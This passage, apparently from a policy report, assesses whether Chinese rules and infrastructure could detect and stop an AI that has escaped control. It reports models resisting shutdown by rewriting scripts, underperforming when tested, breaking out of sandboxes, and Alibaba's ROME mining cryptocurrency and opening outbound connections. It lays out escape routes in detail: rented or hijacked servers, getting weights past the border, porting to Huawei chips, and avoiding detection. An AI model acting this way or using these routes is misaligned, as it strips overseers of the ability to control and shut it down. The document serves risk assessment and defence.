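TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, cites industry reports of that kind of behaviour. In those reports, some models refused to stop when told to and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish a task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment to get a better score and intruded into real systems outside it. The framework doesn't name the models or their developers.

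The biggest change from version 1.0 is that TC260 now lists taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation among the faults of present-day models, alongside made-up answers and weak safety training. In the preface, it adds that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control.

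Version 3.0 also gives far more detail on the risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and has a separate appendix on managing them. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explains the shift in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV. He says models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what they do online can now cause harm in the physical world. The risks TC260 lists include an agent with a legitimate goal deciding by itself to attack a computer system.

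In new text relevant to the national computing network, TC260 warns that flaws in chips, scheduling platforms and cross-regional networks could let someone steal weights or hijack a training job. It also warns that attackers could use up computing resources and that security problems could spread from one pool of machines to another. MIIT, another arm of the government, is making it easier to move jobs between those pools, which may increase the risk of problems spreading.

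TC260 treats open-weight models as both an asset and a problem. People can remove the models' safety mechanisms, and the developer can't push a fix to every copy. Version 3.0 lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use such models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller text of Wen's interview. But Version 3.0 is voluntary, so its prohibitions carry no penalty of their own.

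Although companies have no legal duty to follow the framework, Wen compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure them. A CAC inspector deciding whether a provider's security is adequate needs some standard, and this one has CAC's backing. Regulators don't yet have the tests to go with it. In CCTV News's (央视新闻) *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology centre, says that routine professional tests are urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He doesn't mention tests for whether a model can copy itself or evade shutdown, which are harder to design.

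TC260 covers agents in more detail in a separate 90-page report. It identifies 11 security threats and proposes limits on how much an agent may do by itself and ways for people to intervene. Most of the report is about more immediate problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### The export list of October 2026

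On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology announced a plan to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. From the announcement until the revised list comes into force, exporters have to register any deal involving a technology on the draft list before it goes through, even if the deal was already under way.

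A deal counts as an export if a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The exporter has to state the recipient, country, purpose and expected price.

Under the draft, a model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions, as 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, explains:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights
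- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 all exceed the size limit. A model trained on what the government classes as "important data" would need a licence whatever its size, and a company couldn't export a model trained on "core data" at all.

The draft also covers agents that can reliably break a job into 20 or more steps, coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools. The ministries seem to have set these limits because the abilities have commercial and military value, but the same abilities would help an AI survive without its operators. The draft would ban the export of high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It also lists designs for AI chips and for the fast links in large clusters.

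The export controls have broad exceptions. Customers abroad can keep using Chinese models through apps and online services, because the ministries don't count that as exporting the technology. Publishing a model's weights qualifies for a nearly automatic licence, and technology that is already public is exempt. DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and then published models or licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. AI Safety in China also concluded that the controls won't end the release of open weights. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is allowing the outflow while making clear that it can stop it.

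The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the most interesting item for containment, and is ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. To reach it, 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months at their peak 16-bit speed, or about two months at their peak 8-bit speed. Chinese officials have thus set a numerical threshold for very large training runs. But the duty to register begins with export, so a company that trains such a model and uses it only in China doesn't have to register it. The government has so far not turned the threshold into a domestic reporting rule, though doing so would take little extra drafting.

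Officials enforce the list through paperwork that a company fills in before a sale, so it does little to stop an AI from copying its own weights to a server in another country.

### Could officials find and stop an escaped model under these rules?

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model on its own 10,000 chips and, during testing, the model copies itself to sixteen rented accelerators in Guizhou. The company didn't have to tell anyone that it was training or testing the model. The operator in Guizhou has a verified name for the account and months of logs, but it had no duty to ask what the customer was running. If the company discovers the copy and calls the authorities, they can trace the account, enter the building and have the servers disconnected. If the company doesn't discover the copy, or doesn't report it, probably nobody else will notice until the model does something conspicuous.

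| What a shutdown needs | Where it stands in China |
|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Partly built, with no general legal duty for private clusters to join |
| Reports of large training runs | Missing, apart from models bound for export |
| Identity checks on renters | In law |
| Inspection | In law, but for content and network security |
| Power to order a shutdown | In law, but not written for AI |
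| Built-in ways to stop an AI | On paper only |

The register covers commercial sites more fully than those companies build for their own use. Companies that run data centres or cloud services for customers need a telecoms licence, so officials have a list of them even if their sites haven't joined the national computing network. A company that builds a cluster for its own use doesn't need that licence. Officials may still know about the building from its land, power and construction permits, but those don't show how many AI chips are inside.

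Chinese police have strong inspection powers by Western standards. Under rules from 2018, they can enter the machine rooms of internet companies and data centres, check their security measures and probe their systems remotely for weaknesses. Officers know what to look for when checking for banned content or missing logs, but recognising an AI that is running without permission is much harder. They would probably need the original developer to tell them what the weights look like, and a model that had altered its own weights wouldn't match exactly.

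No Chinese law has a clause on switching off a rogue AI, but officials' existing powers may be enough. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, the Cybersecurity Law lets them require operators to take technical and other necessary measures to stop the harm from spreading, which would easily cover disconnecting a server. In a major emergency, the State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve restrictions on network traffic across a whole region. Having these powers does not mean officials would use them quickly enough, or at all.

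The missing training reports matter most before an escape. If CAC knew which companies were training the most capable models, it could ask about their security, keep an emergency contact at each and perhaps hold a way to identify each model. Without reports, it relies on what companies choose to publish and on informal contact with them. At most a few dozen companies can train such models, so informal contact may cover much of the gap, though it would work least well with a company that had something to hide.

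### Content control or fear of losing control?

Beijing designed the rules largely to control information. The generative AI measures apply fully to services that could sway the public but exempt models that only a company's employees can use. If officials had been concerned mainly about a model escaping, they would have had little reason to exempt those internal models.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese authorities still don't treat loss of control as urgent. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in a long report but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The report predates version 3.0, which describes models disabling their own shutdown scripts. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an analyst, Hart, says that Beijing used earlier talks with Washington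 mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise.

The export list also reflects commercial and nationalist concerns. 荣 calls the list the start of a phase that puts "technological sovereignty" first, and traces it partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy the company for at least $2 billion in December 2025. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. The case did not involve fears that Manus was about to escape human control. TC260 also used a safety framework to complain about countries that use export controls to cut off China's supply of chips.

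Still, it's hard to explain everything as information control, since censorship doesn't require a warning about models that hide their abilities from testers. AI Safety in China reports that in September 2026, before the new framework came out, CAC itself flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that one purpose of the new export list was to keep AI under human control, and that technology for generating malicious code could endanger everyone if "non-state actors" got hold of it. In a July speech to the World AI Conference, President Xi encouraged open source and also called for strengthening "risk awareness" and keeping AI controllable.

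Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against focusing on only one half of that speech. He points out that Chinese leaders have said for years that they want development and security together, and that the generative AI measures commit the state to giving both equal emphasis. He says leaders know the two can conflict and haven't yet decided how to balance them. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly says that AI safety has risen on the government's agenda, but that the government hasn't made up its mind about it.

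The motive affects which tools officials already have. A state that wants to control what people publish needs real names, stored logs, access to data centres and the power to take a service offline at short notice, all of which would help against a rogue AI. It has much less need to know what a company is training privately. A duty to report and test powerful models before release would be a good sign that Beijing's concern about losing control of AI is real and growing, because it would do little for censorship.

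## How could a rogue AI gain use of machines in China, and what stands in its way?

A rogue AI could gain use of chips in China by renting them under a false or borrowed identity, breaking into poorly secured servers, starting out inside a Chinese developer's own systems, or finding people who want to run it. There is no public record of an AI copying itself onto Chinese machines without permission. In the closest case, a model being trained on Alibaba's cloud mined cryptocurrency on chips its developers had meant for something else.

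China's identity checks make renting machines harder than in most countries, but they do little to block the other routes. China's filtering of cross-border internet traffic and the unfamiliar software on Huawei's chips would probably delay an AI by days or weeks but not keep it out.

### Can an AI install a copy of itself?

To use a machine it has rented or broken into, an AI has to copy its weights there, install the software that runs them and start that software. Three research groups have tested whether models can do this.

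In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 AI systems to copy themselves into a second container, a sealed-off software environment. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten tries. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory had 21 models each run a service on a computing cluster while an automated process kept shutting parts of it down. To pass, a model had to set up a separate copy that the process didn't affect. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the American group Palisade Research went further, telling models to break into another machine and get a copy of an AI running there.

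| Study | What the AI had at the start | Best success rate | What a defended data centre would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A login for a container on the same server | 70% | Getting an account, crossing a network, avoiding monitoring |
| Liu and colleagues | Permission to start new services on the cluster | 70% | Getting in, limits on permissions |
| Air and colleagues | The address of a server with one planted weakness | 81% | Firewalls, intrusion detection, finding a target |

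The 81 percent rate was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had no access to its own weights, so the researchers had it install one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models instead. Qwen models that tried to copy themselves succeeded in at most 33 percent of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers them to 72 and 27 percent.

In the Shanghai test, 18 of the 21 models started extra copies at least once, but only seven ever put one beyond the reach of the shutdown process. The others kept adding copies to the service that was shrinking.

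All three tests were far easier than a real break-in. Even the servers in the Palisade test had no defences beyond the flawed application, and they stored login details where an intruder could find them. But the success rate of Anthropic's models in that test rose from 6 percent for one released in May 2025 to 81 percent for one released nine months later, and newer models are stronger still. We can learn little from these results about whether an AI could get into a well-defended data centre, but they suggest that an AI already inside one could set itself up.

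They also provide little evidence about whether an AI would try to replicate itself unprompted, because the Palisade models were following instructions. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025.

### Renting under a false or borrowed identity

To rent chips, an AI needs an account and money. Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s from ordinary cloud companies. At that rate, sixteen H100s, enough to run a one-terabyte model, would cost about $29,000 to $46,000 a month. Chinese prices may differ, but an AI that could do paid work or commit fraud might well be able to afford this.

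Opening an account is the harder part in China, because cloud companies there must verify every customer. A firm that doesn't exist, like the one in the earlier Guizhou example, should fail the check, since the operator can look up Chinese business licences in a public government register. Foreign companies may be easier to fake, because an operator in Guizhou has no equally simple way to check a company registered in Cyprus.

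An AI could use an account in a real person's or company's name instead of inventing a customer. It could steal a company's login, or pay someone to open an account and hand it over. China's anti-fraud law forbids people to sell or lend their verified accounts, which suggests that the practice was common enough to worry legislators. The Fudan experiment resembles the situation after a login has been stolen. The AI had to authenticate before it received a machine, but the researchers had given it the credentials, so the test didn't show whether it could have obtained them itself.

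Checks also depend on how carefully each company applies them. The government's computing marketplace has about 200 providers, and a rogue AI would need only one that accepted poor documents or sublet its machines without asking questions.

Even so, China checks the identity of cloud customers more strictly than most countries do. Many Western cloud companies ask only for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. A rogue AI would probably try those companies first, unless it wanted machines that Western governments couldn't switch off. If investigators suspect an account opened with a borrowed Chinese identity, they can also question the person whose name is on it.

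### Breaking into poorly secured servers

A rogue AI that breaks into machines doesn't need an identity or money. But it has to find a machine it can reach over the internet, with a weakness it can exploit and enough memory for its weights. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would be the main bottleneck, because few internet-facing servers have suitable chips.

Many people leave AI servers open to the internet. Ollama, for example, is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach it, but changing one setting lets anyone online reach it too. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey by two security companies, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. China had the most, with a little over 30 percent (The Hacker News, 2026), or about 53,000 servers.

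Few of these open servers would be much use to an advanced AI. More than a third appeared only once in the survey, and a core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. Many are on home networks. The most common models have 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually compressed to 4 bits each, so the larger ones take up about 7 gigabytes. A server bought to run a model that size can't hold a one-terabyte model. An open server mostly lets strangers question the installed model, and doesn't automatically give them control of the machine. But nearly half of the servers in the survey could also use software tools, which makes them more dangerous.

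China's large share partly reflects its population. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack counted a little over 25,000 open Ollama servers worldwide in April 2026. That is far fewer than SentinelLABS found, probably because a single search misses machines that come and go. About 7,600 were in the European Union, including 3,550 in Germany, which ranked third after China and the United States. Since the US had more than Germany, that leaves at most about 14,000 for China, or 10 per million people, compared with 42 per million in Germany. By this measure, careless set-up is widespread, and Germany has more of it per person than China.

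Commercial data centres are better targets. No public test has measured how well Chinese ones would resist an AI, but their defences probably vary a great deal. Alibaba has a large security staff, while the owner of a few thousand chips in the western desert may have hardly any. In rented buildings, each tenant has to secure its own machines. In a busy data centre, though, if an AI took enough computing power to halve the speed of a customer's job, the customer would probably complain.

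An AI that got in could spread before anyone reacted. In one Palisade demonstration, a small Qwen model copied itself through a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. None of the machines was in China, and the researchers had prepared each one for the test. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. The models also varied how they transferred and set up their copies, so defenders couldn't look for a single pattern. In an AI data centre, the copying might not stand out, because large file transfers and heavy chip use are normal there.

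### Starting inside a Chinese developer's systems

A model that a Chinese company is training or testing already runs on Chinese chips, and its weights are in the country. It doesn't need to open an account or break into someone else's server. The barrier it faces is the developer's own security.

The best evidence comes from *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team that was training a model called ROME with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. ROME could run code and use software tools inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting other systems.

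Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. ROME's logs showed that it had started these actions itself.

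*Let It Flow* (2025) reports two especially serious actions by ROME. It opened an encrypted connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This kind of connection can let someone outside control the machine even if a firewall blocks incoming connections. ROME also used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. None of its tasks asked for either action, and neither would have helped it finish them.

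ROME used computing power without permission, but the paper doesn't describe it copying its weights or trying to survive a shutdown. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, meaning that ROME picked it up as a means to something else. It's hard to say what, since mining earned no credit on the tasks. ROME may instead have been repeating things it had seen in its training data. The evidence that ROME, rather than a human intruder, was responsible comes from logs that only the team has examined.

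The incident is somewhat reassuring about Alibaba's security, but less so about how developers monitor their models. The firewall caught the traffic, but nothing in the training process had warned the team. The problem continued after the first alert because the team looked for a human cause while training went on. A company that ran its own cluster without a commercial firewall watching outgoing traffic might have noticed only a higher electricity bill. The team later trained its model on examples of safe behaviour, which makes a repeat less likely, but the model still needs a secure sandbox.

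American developers have had similar trouble. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites the ROME case along with two OpenAI incident reports from September 2026, one on models communicating without permission through temporary file-hosting services and the other on unauthorised writes to a software repository. China differs in who could step in from outside. If a model took over part of a Chinese company's internal cluster, foreign officials would probably not hear about it, and Chinese officials might not either.

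### People who want to host it

Some people might knowingly run a rogue AI, so it might not have to deceive anyone. A criminal group might run it for profit, a company might decide its work was worth the risk, and an enthusiast might think it deserved to exist. The host would supply the identity, money and chips, and could install the software by hand.

There is little direct evidence about how many people would do this, in China or elsewhere. People do readily give AI agents control of their computers. Liu and colleagues describe how OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI run commands, edit files and use a web browser on its owner's machine, spread virally in early 2026. SentinelLABS found at least 201 open servers running a standard set of instructions written to remove a model's safety limits. Most of these people presumably wanted a useful assistant or an uncensored chatbot, which is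 very different from wanting to shelter an AI that the authorities were trying to shut down.

Air and colleagues think criminals or state-backed hackers could release an AI deliberately, and they consider this a separate danger that faces fewer obstacles than an AI escaping by itself. Every model that copied itself in their experiments is free to download, and the smaller ones run on a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

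Chinese law does little to stop someone from hosting a rogue AI until the AI does harm. China's generative AI measures don't cover people who run a model only for themselves, and a person who owns the chips doesn't have to show identification to a cloud company. The cost of hardware limits hosting more than the law does. One server that could hold a leading model would cost a private buyer millions of yuan, so most private hosts could run only small models. A host with a whole data centre would be much more dangerous, and it might be a state laboratory that wanted to study the AI. None of this is particular to China, except that foreign courts couldn't make a Chinese host stop.

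### Getting the weights across the border

China filters internet traffic at its border, mainly to block banned content and the tools people use to reach it. The filter blocks Hugging Face, the main foreign site for sharing open-weight models, and disrupts some encrypted connections it can't identify. It isn't designed to stop large files, and a model's encrypted weights look much like any other encrypted data.

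The filter and crowded international links do slow traffic down. The time a transfer takes depends on the speed an AI could keep up:

| Speed | Qwen model from the Palisade test (119 gigabytes) | Leading model (1 terabyte) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 26 hours | 9 days |

A nine-day transfer would give a developer searching for the AI plenty of time to trace it. But the AI could use several connections at once, or send the weights through a company that leases a private line into China. It could also compress the weights from 16 bits to 4, which would shrink the file by three quarters but make the model somewhat less capable. An accomplice could also carry the weights into China on a hard drive. Chinese engineers reportedly carried training data out of the country this way.

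China's border would hardly hinder a rogue AI that runs on an open-weight model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish weights that anyone in the country can download from domestic sites. The AI would have to bring in only its instructions and whatever it had learned since it began running, which might fit in a few megabytes. In some of the Palisade runs, the AI worked out that the weights it had been told to copy were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face, though nobody had suggested this. In China it would have needed a domestic site.

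The border is therefore a barrier mainly to closed Western models, which are among the most capable. It has to stop every attempt, because once one copy of the weights is inside, more copies can be sent over domestic networks, and each can run without any connection to the outside world.

### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

An AI that reaches Nvidia chips in China needs no new software. Foreign chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, made up half of the stock of AI chips in China at the start of 2026. Chinese production during the year may have cut that share to about a third, so an AI that could use only Nvidia chips would be unable to use a growing majority of the stock.

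To run on a Huawei Ascend chip, a model needs new kernels, the small programs that carry out each mathematical operation. *CANN Bench* (2026) explains that a programmer writing kernels for Huawei's CANN software has to control where data sits in the chip's memory, divide it into blocks, and coordinate two kinds of processing unit. Writing for Nvidia's CUDA involves similar work, but CUDA programmers have far more public examples to learn from. New models often use new operations, which also need kernels written for them.

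DeepSeek's experience shows how much harder this is for training than for inference. In August 2025, news reports said it had failed to complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

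Inference went much better. Within hours of DeepSeek releasing its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its entire line of linked Ascend systems could run it, according to the South China Morning Post. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that three other Chinese chipmakers, including Moore Threads, also had it working that day. By December, DeepSeek was handling substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, generating about 138 tokens (around 100 words) a second for each user.

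Huawei's chips have been catching up in training too. Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4 (The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a later project that adjusted all of V4-Flash's weights on 128 of Huawei's 910C chips, completing 800 training steps without a failure. That is still a much smaller job than training a leading model from scratch, and in June Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*), but the report came from a Chinese financial newspaper citing unnamed industry sources (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek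 reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*).

An escaped model is already trained, so it could operate with inference alone, and DeepSeek has released much of the software for this for free. In September it published versions of its core libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An observer quoted in Chu (2026), *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run Global Times, says that adapting models to Ascend used to take substantial time, with high barriers and slow returns. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) already call Huawei's software ecosystem mature.

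A model built like DeepSeek's could probably use this code with few changes. A closed American model with a different, secret design would have to write some of its kernels for Ascend itself, because nobody else has written them.

Coding models are bad at this without help. When they get one attempt, at most 2.1 percent of their Ascend kernels work, compared with 44 to 53 percent of their CUDA kernels, according to figures collected by Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CANNBot-CAKE*, a paper from Huawei. The likely reason is that the models saw very little Ascend code in training. They do far better with Ascend-specific guidance and a chance to test their code and fix it:

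- In January 2026, *AscendCraft* (2026) reported that a guided system got 90 percent of 52 kernels right. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 13 percent when it wrote them directly.
- In August, *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reported that an agent system designed for Ascend passed 85 percent of 1,060 tests, while one designed for CUDA passed 9 to 15 percent.
- In October, Huawei's CAKE system, which uses existing language models, passed all 1,060 standard tests for 53 operations and 98 percent of a larger hidden set. Its kernels ran about a third faster than the baseline on average.

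CAKE is open source, so an escaped AI could download the guidance along with the tools. But these tests cover single operations, and running a large model also requires making hundreds of kernels work together across many chips. The AI would also need an Ascend chip to test its code on. It might not have to enter China for that, because Huawei Cloud has begun offering Ascend 950 computing to customers abroad, as TechNode reported in December.

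A capable coding model with a test chip might take days or weeks to move itself from Nvidia chips to Ascend, although nobody has published a trial of this. It would have to do most of the work only once, because every later copy on the same type of chip could use the same kernels.

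## What could a rogue AI do with a small share of China's capacity?

With one percent of the AI chips in mainland China, a rogue AI could run about 1,100 copies of a leading open-weight model and work on tens of thousands of long tasks at once. Or it could spend about five months training a new model on the scale of most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. One percent would probably be enough for the AI to survive and do serious harm. But it would be poorly placed to out-research the leading AI developers, since the largest has nearly 50 times as much computing power for research alone.

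China has an estimated 1.8 million H100e, so a 1% share would be 18,000 H100e. That share is an assumption for the arithmetic, not a forecast, and it would be a lot for an AI to get hold of. Eighteen thousand chips would fill about six of the data centres planned for China's western deserts. Renting that many H100s would cost $1.1 million to $1.7 million a day at the cloud prices that Air and colleagues give. The number of copies the AI could run is proportional to the number of chips.

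### Copies and tasks

Memory limits how many copies of a model the chips can run. In Air and colleagues' tests, a mid-sized Qwen model with 122 billion parameters ran on two H100s, so 18,000 H100s could run 9,000 copies. A one-terabyte model would fit on thirteen H100s with little working space left, but servers usually hold eight chips each, so in practice it needs sixteen, which allows about 1,100 copies.

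Each copy can work on many tasks at once, which is called batching. Whenever a chip fetches the weights from memory to write a token, it can apply them to 50 tasks instead of one, and produce 50 tokens in little more time than it takes to produce one. But each task needs its own memory for notes on the text so far, and every task slows down as more of them share a chip.

Zuo, Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off on Huawei's own chips in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). They ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 Ascend 910Cs, using 96 to process the prompts and 160 to generate the answers. The table shows the results for the 160 chips that generated answers.

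| Tasks per chip | Tokens per second for each task | Tokens per second for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
| 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 8 | 67 | 538 |

A share of 18,000 H100e equals about 23,400 Ascend 910Cs, enough for 91 groups like the one in the test. At 96 tasks per chip, they could run 1.4 million tasks at once, each at about 15 words a second. Reducing the load to 8 tasks per chip would lower the total to 116,000 tasks at once, but each would run more than three times as fast.

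The figure of 1.4 million is too high for the work a rogue AI would probably want to do. Each task in the test used about 4,000 tokens of text, while an agent searching a large program for security holes might need 100,000. The notes grow with the text, so a chip could hold about 4 of these longer tasks instead of 96, and the total would fall to about 58,000. The speeds also come from engineers at Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow, who tuned the system themselves. The engineers assumed that a shortcut, in which the model guesses one token ahead, works 70 percent of the time.

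In this set-up, a single copy of the model runs across all 160 writing chips. The 91 big copies would probably get more done than 1,500 small ones on sixteen chips each, because each chip would use less of its memory for weights and have more left for tasks. But the AI would be more likely to survive as small copies, because they could run in hundreds of places, while the loss of one data centre could shut down a whole big copy.

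### The same share in other chips

The H100e measures arithmetic, so it says little about how many copies a set of chips can hold. Here is the same 18,000 H100e in three kinds of chip:

| Chip | Number of chips | Total memory (terabytes) | Copies, at sixteen chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 18,000 | 1,440 | 1,100 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 23,400 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Nvidia H20 | 120,000 | 11,500 | 7,500 |

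An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e but has 96 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100. If the AI held its one percent entirely in H20s instead of H100s, it would have eight times the memory and could run nearly seven times as many copies. But it would have to obtain 8 percent of all the H20s China has bought, and they would be no faster than the H100s at reading long documents, because that depends mostly on arithmetic.

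The difference is smaller for Huawei's 910C. Zuo and colleagues compare its 1,943 tokens a second with a published figure of 2,172 for an H100 running the same model. The 910C therefore does about 89 percent as much of this work as an H100, although it counts as only 77 percent of one. The comparison is rough because the H100 was handling 128 tasks at once and the 910C was handling 96.

### Training a new model

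An H100 can do at most about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (18,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 160 days

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the time, but it is harder to keep stable.

This is close to a best case for the AI, because it assumes that all the chips are in one place with fast links between them and that nobody interrupts the run for five months. A rogue AI's chips would more likely be scattered across many sites, which would slow training badly, though it wouldn't matter for running separate copies. Training would also use the AI's whole share of chips, leaving none to run copies of itself until the run ended.

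A run of that size would still be very useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The strongest models may have needed more. Replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for this and considers a case in which Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the 18,000 H100s 16 months.

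The final training run also uses only part of the computing needed to develop a model. Developers first run many experiments to find out what works, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that these took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A rogue AI could skip many of the experiments if it knew a leading developer's methods, but developers guard them closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A model that escaped with its developer's code would have a large advantage over one that had to rely on published research.

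The AI might not need to train a model from scratch, because it could improve existing weights with reinforcement learning. According to figures from 机器之心, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet the newer model scored 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability and the older one 130. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. So 18,000 H100s could probably have produced an improvement of that size in well under 160 days.

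### How efficiency gains change the sums

Better training methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They put 179 models on one scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing power alone, and credited the rest of the improvement to better methods. Results differed widely between the three families, so the estimate's range runs from no gain to fiftyfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

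The table shows how long 18,000 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 days | 160 days | 160 days |
| Threefold | 160 days | 54 days | 18 days |
| Sixfold | 160 days | 27 days | 5 days |

By then, of course, the leading models would be better too.

A rogue AI might not get the full benefit of these gains. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help only a little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, one method improves efficiency by 10 percent in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale would slow self-improvement at large AI companies only slightly. It would probably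 matter more for an AI with 18,000 H100s, which would need 16 days to run each 10²⁵-operation experiment.

### What the leading developers have

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% range (H100e) | Multiple of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 97 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 88 |
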